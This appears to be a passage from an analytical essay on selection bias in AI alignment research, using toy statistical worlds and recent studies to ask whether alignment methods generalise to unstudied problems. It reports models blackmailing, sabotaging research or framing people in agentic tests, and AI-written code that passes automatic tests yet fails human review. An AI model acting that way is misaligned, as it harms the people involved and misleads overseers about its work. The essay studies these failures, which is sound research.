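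A slow problem that nobody has happened to take up is a random gap, which a larger sample of studied problems would probably fill. But if funders reject every project that can't report results within three years, the gap is structural, and more research under the same rules will never fill it.

Suppose there are 200 problems at each of five feedback speeds. Researchers study half of the problems that give feedback within a year and none of the slower ones. The table gives the share of problems that are lethal at each speed in two imaginary worlds, Rising and Falling.

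| Time to feedback | Studied problems | Lethal share in Rising | Lethal share in Falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 100 | 6% | 6% |
| A month | 100 | 8% | 8% |
| A year | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| Ten years | 0 | 20% | 5% |
| Never | 0 | 40% | 1% |

In both worlds, 24 of the 300 studied problems are lethal (8%). In Rising, 144 of the 700 unstudied problems are lethal (21%), so claim B (studied problems are less lethal than unstudied ones) is true. In Falling, only 36 of the 700 are lethal (5%), so claim B is false.

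No analysis of the 300 studied problems can distinguish the two worlds, because both predict the same results for them. By Bayes' rule, someone who began by thinking the worlds equally likely should still think so afterwards. Studying the other 300 problems that give feedback within a year wouldn't help either. Extending the trend to the two slowest groups gives 12% and 14%, which are wrong in both worlds. A critic might still have good reasons to believe in Rising, such as an argument about why hidden faults are dangerous, but the conclusion would then rest on that argument and not on the data.

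If lethality itself affects which problems researchers choose, the studied problems can be misleading even within their own range. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that selection can have this effect by constructing two models that match exactly on the selected data but differ on the population. In one hypothetical field, 100 of the 200 slow problems are lethal, and researchers avoid danger, studying 20% of the lethal problems and 60% of the mild ones. In another, only 50 of the 200 slow problems are lethal, and researchers study 40% of each kind. Both groups study 20 lethal problems and 60 mild ones, so the studied problems alone can't show which group is avoiding danger.

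Outside information can sometimes fill the gap. Recall the 400 problems whose experiments are cheap or expensive and whose failures are visible or hidden. Researchers there chose by cost, which raised the lethal share of fast problems from 8% in the population to 9.1% among those they studied. Among the studied fast problems, 10% of those with cheap experiments are lethal, compared with 4% of those with expensive ones. If a survey shows that two-thirds of all fast problems have cheap experiments, the correct figure follows from a formula that Bareinboim and colleagues give for such cases:

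P(lethal | fast) = 10% × 2/3 + 4% × 1/3 = 8%

The survey only has to record costs, so nobody needs to know how lethal the unstudied problems are. But the formula needs some studied problems at each cost level. If researchers had never studied an expensive problem, the 4% figure would be missing.

### Reweighting, Heckman's model and bounds

Statisticians often correct a selected sample by reweighting it. A studied problem that had a 10% chance of being studied represents ten problems like it, so it counts ten times. This works if these chances are correct. The next table uses the earlier example of 100 problems, 42 of them studied, in which feedback and lethality are unrelated in the population.

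| Group | Studied | True chance | Reweighted | Chance in a simpler model | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, lethal | 20 | 80% | 25 | 87.5% | 22.9 |
| Fast, mild | 10 | 40% | 25 | 35% | 28.6 |
| Slow, lethal | 10 | 40% | 25 | 35% | 28.6 |
| Slow, mild | 2 | 8% | 25 | 14% | 14.3 |
| Odds ratio | 0.4 | | 1 | | 0.4 |

Reweighting with the true chances of being studied restores the odds ratio of 1. The simpler model assumes that each trait multiplies the chance of being studied by 2.5, regardless of the other trait. Its estimated chances are all fairly close to the true ones, but reweighting with them leaves the odds ratio at 0.4, because the weights cancel out when the ratio is calculated.

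If selection follows a log-additive model, only the interaction between the traits distorts the odds ratio. Gkatzionis and colleagues point out that reweighting with such a model but no interaction therefore amounts to assuming there is no distortion to correct. A logistic model without interactions, which many applied researchers use for convenience, assumes that the distortion is small. Gkatzionis and colleagues recommend including interactions, but estimating one here would require knowing how lethal the unstudied problems are. Their example with British families worked because the full study had records for everyone, and they note that anyone with such records wouldn't need to restrict the analysis to the selected group.

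Reweighting also can't account for problems that have no chance of being studied. Such problems would need infinite weight, and the sample contains none of them to apply it to.

The economist James Heckman proposed another correction in 1979, for cases where an unrecorded factor affects both selection and the outcome. Suppose researchers sometimes take up a problem because they have a hunch that it is dangerous. They need a stronger hunch to take up a slow problem than a fast one, so the slow problems they do study will be unusually lethal for their speed.

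Heckman's method first estimates p, each problem's chance of being studied, from its recorded traits. It then fits a line to the lethality scores of the studied problems, with an extra term for the hidden influence:

average lethality = a + b × feedback + c × λ(p)

λ(p) is the average strength of the hidden influence among studied problems whose chance of selection was p. It is 0.80 standard deviations for a chance of 50%, 1.75 for 10% and 2.67 for 1%. The coefficient c measures how closely the hidden influence is related to lethality. If c is 0.5, studied problems with a 10% chance score on average about 0.88 points higher on lethality than all problems with the same feedback, and those with a 50% chance score 0.40 points higher. Subtracting these amounts from the studied problems' scores leaves the relation between feedback and lethality in the whole population.

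Bareinboim and colleagues note that the method assumes linear relationships and normal distributions. Lethality may fit neither assumption, since a few problems could account for nearly all the danger. The method also needs the recorded traits of unstudied problems. It works best when one trait affects whether researchers study a problem but is unrelated to its lethality, such as the result of a funding lottery. Without such a trait, the answer depends heavily on the exact shape of λ. For problems that nobody ever studies, the method extends the fitted line, the same extrapolation that failed in both Rising and Falling.

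Bounds avoid these assumptions by giving a range instead of a single estimate. In the example with five feedback speeds, 24 studied problems are lethal, and anywhere from none to all of the 700 unstudied ones could be too. The lethal share of all 1,000 problems is therefore between 2.4% and 72.4%. If researchers chose only by feedback, the 300 unstudied problems at the three fastest speeds should contain another 24 lethal ones, which narrows the range to between 4.8% and 44.8%.

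One could narrow the range further by assuming that lethality never falls as feedback gets slower. At least 10% of the 400 slowest problems would then be lethal, which raises the lower limit to 8.8%. At least 64 of the 700 unstudied problems, or 9.1%, would be lethal, compared with 8% of the studied ones. Claim B would then follow, but only because we had assumed most of what the critics were trying to show.

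### Do alignment methods carry over?

A model's training data don't fully determine how it will behave in new situations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents describing how they should behave, then put them through the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on the documents. As in Rising and Falling, the shared examples fit more than one pattern outside them. A method's success on studied problems is therefore weak evidence of how it will do elsewhere until someone tests it there.

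Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues checked this for agentic misalignment in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and tested it in scenarios that give it an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Amount, in tokens (word pieces) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
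| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | About 29 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of that kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a broader range of failures. Another dataset contained advice conversations, in which a user faces a dilemma and the model only discusses it. These conversations look much less like the tests, but training on them produced a model that did better in an older version of the audits.

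Released models differ in a similar way. Leike reported a near-zero blackmail rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had been trained on scenarios resembling the tests. In situations far from that training, it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was never trained on that data. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate is therefore poor evidence about its behaviour in general.

Other broad training also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AI systems behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

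These results contradict claim C as a general rule, since some methods carried over to situations unlike their training data. They support a narrower version, because methods aimed closely at one test carried over badly. However, the large scenario set and the advice data both reduced misbehaviour in the tests to about 1%, and only the audits showed that the advice data were better. For a problem with no audit, researchers would have no way to choose between two methods that looked equally successful. Kutasov and colleagues also say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios their evaluations don't cover.

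Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* covers ten kinds of failure, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods to improve a small model's scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score.

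For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and usually worked in open-ended conversations with an auditing model. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which agrees with what Kutasov and colleagues found about training on a single kind of scenario.

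The ten unseen benchmarks varied in how much generalisation they required. For power seeking, the new test used different games from the same collection. For prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, the new test switched to an AI agent using tools. Success on new games is only weak evidence that a method would work on a different kind of failure.

The failures were also selected. Chen and colleagues used a failure only if researchers had benchmarks for it, and only with a model that scored between 5% and 90% of the maximum on each. This makes sense for an experiment, because measuring an improvement requires a score that can change. But it excludes every problem with no feedback. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Some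 of those could become dangerous in more capable models.

An earlier experiment had more mixed results. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weak model's answers. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise an AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it could. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in a week, and the copies of Claude reached 0.97 in another five days.

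Their best method, developed on chat tasks, scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. It tried only one method there, with a simple way of scoring, so that result may not mean much. Anthropic had chosen this problem because it has a single objective measure of success, and it says that most alignment problems are much less neat. In a December 2026 update from Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey also writes that alignment training often generalises poorly.

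Even a score of 1 in every test would not establish that the result would hold when people supervise an AI far more capable than themselves. The designers can score the experiment only because they know the right answers that the weak model lacks. With such an AI, nobody would know the answers that the human supervisors lacked.

### Automatic tests and human judgement

The difference between passing a quick test and producing the result people want is easier to see in software, because expert programmers can examine the finished work. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI systems, had an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own automatic tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions by hand, including four that had passed the tests, and found none ready to use as it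 stood.

The four that passed still had some value. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix them, while the original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation, but only one got the main function wrong. The automatic tests measured only part of what the projects needed.

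METR (2026) repeated the comparison with 296 AI submissions, covering 95 tasks and five models. Four of the projects' maintainers reviewed them without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the submissions that had passed the automatic tests. That figure is adjusted for the reviewers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had adopted. On average, the models' success rates were 24 percentage points lower under human review than under automatic scoring.

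The gap may have been widening. Success under human review rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than success in the automatic tests. But METR considers this weak evidence, and the difference is smaller among the best models of their time. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models might do better. METR doesn't claim to have found a basic limit on what AI can do, because the agents had only one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after a review.

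METR's studies are relevant to claim C because they show that work can score well on a quick test and still fail a broader standard, even within a single task. The software projects' maintainers could discover this because they knew what acceptable code looks like. Nobody can yet review a plan for controlling a superintelligence in the same way. The studies don't show how large the gap would be in alignment, or that methods which pass quick tests are useless there.

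METR points out that its 2025 study also had a selection effect. The study could only use tasks with good automatic tests, and such tasks may be more clearly defined than most. If so, agents might do even worse on the tasks that METR had to leave out.

More recent evidence suggests that AI progress depends on the kind of task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises a press report on METR's latest tests. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that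 models fall short on open-ended tasks, but thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

This evidence concerns what AI systems can do, and a system that is bad at philosophy may still be well aligned. It matters for claim C because AI systems now do a growing share of alignment research. If they are much better at problems with checkable answers, research effort will probably move further towards those problems. Chen and colleagues raise a related worry. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took about 30 minutes. Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days, so research on them would be much slower. Meanwhile, capabilities would keep improving because feedback on them is easier to get.

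In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, and think society's resilience is the most neglected. Resilience has an advantage against unstudied problems because nobody has to identify them beforehand. For example, a hospital that can treat patients without its computers is safer whichever fault shuts them down. Resilience would be much less useful against a catastrophe from which people couldn't recover.

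### Studies that could be done

To address these statistical difficulties, the organisers of a new study could list alignment problems and have raters score each one's lethality and speed of feedback before researchers choose which to work on. The raters shouldn't know which problems are popular or funded, and they should include people who disagree about AI risk. A year later, the organisers would record which problems researchers had taken up.

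Comparing the ratings of studied and unstudied problems would test claim B directly, at least for the problems on the list. It would also show how feedback and lethality jointly affect the choice of problems, so researchers could estimate the interaction that reweighting requires. A random sample of about 85 problems would be enough to give the usual significance test an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.3 between feedback and lethality.

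Ratings of lethality are guesses, though. If they had a correlation of 0.5 with actual lethality and their errors were unrelated to feedback, the observable correlation would weaken to −0.15, and the study would need about 350 problems. If raters tended to assume that anything hard to test must be dangerous, a larger sample would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias. Using two panels, and showing only one of them information about feedback, could reveal this bias.

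A funder could then hold a lottery among the problems with poor feedback, supporting perhaps 20 and leaving another 20 as a comparison. Every problem on that part of the list would have a chance of being studied, which would remove the structural gap. In the example with five feedback speeds, a random sample of 20 problems from the slowest group would contain about eight lethal ones in Rising and probably none in Falling. The two worlds would be easy to distinguish if studying a problem revealed how lethal it was.

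An ordinary randomised experiment wouldn't achieve this. Bareinboim and Pearl (2012) stress in *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference* that randomised experiments can't remove selection bias. If a company randomly assigned two training methods to the failures it already studies, it could learn which works better on them but nothing about other failures. The lottery helps because it randomises which problems people study.

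Its main purpose would be to find out whether work on slow problems makes any progress. One practical measure is whether a team finds a valid test for a problem that previously had none. The organisers could also ask each team to predict, before starting, whether existing methods would solve its problem. A team that later built a test could use it to check its prediction, which would give direct evidence about claim C. With only 20 projects, the results would be imprecise. Even if none succeeded, the true success rate could be as high as about 14%, which might be well worth funding for a sufficiently lethal problem.

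Claim C could also be tested with fewer resources. Developers could save today's models and training methods, wait for people to discover new kinds of failure, and then check whether the saved methods prevent them. Chen and colleagues hid a benchmark from their agents, but people had already chosen it as a measure of a known failure. A failure that nobody had described when the methods were saved would be a harder and fairer test. After several years, developers would know how often the methods prevented failures their inventors hadn't foreseen, though they would still have no results for failures that nobody had discovered.

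Researchers could compare later incidents with the problems that people were studying beforehand. Suppose 40 of 100 listed problems were being studied, and ten serious incidents follow over three years, two from studied problems and eight from unstudied ones. The incident rate is then 5 per 100 studied problems and about 13 per 100 unstudied ones. With so few incidents, this difference could be due to chance. If every problem were equally likely to cause an incident, two or fewer of the ten would come from studied problems about 17% of the time.

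Even with more data, the difference could mean either that researchers had chosen milder problems or that their work had prevented incidents. If raters had earlier judged the studied and unstudied problems equally lethal, successful research would be the more likely explanation. Comparing the problems selected by the lottery with those not selected would give better evidence, because chance alone would have decided which received the extra work.

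Investigators should also count the incidents that match nothing on the list. If three of the ten matched nothing, the list would be missing an important part of the population of problems, and readers should allow for that gap in its results. Even a list that accounted for every incident might omit a problem like Concealment, which could go for years without causing an incident.
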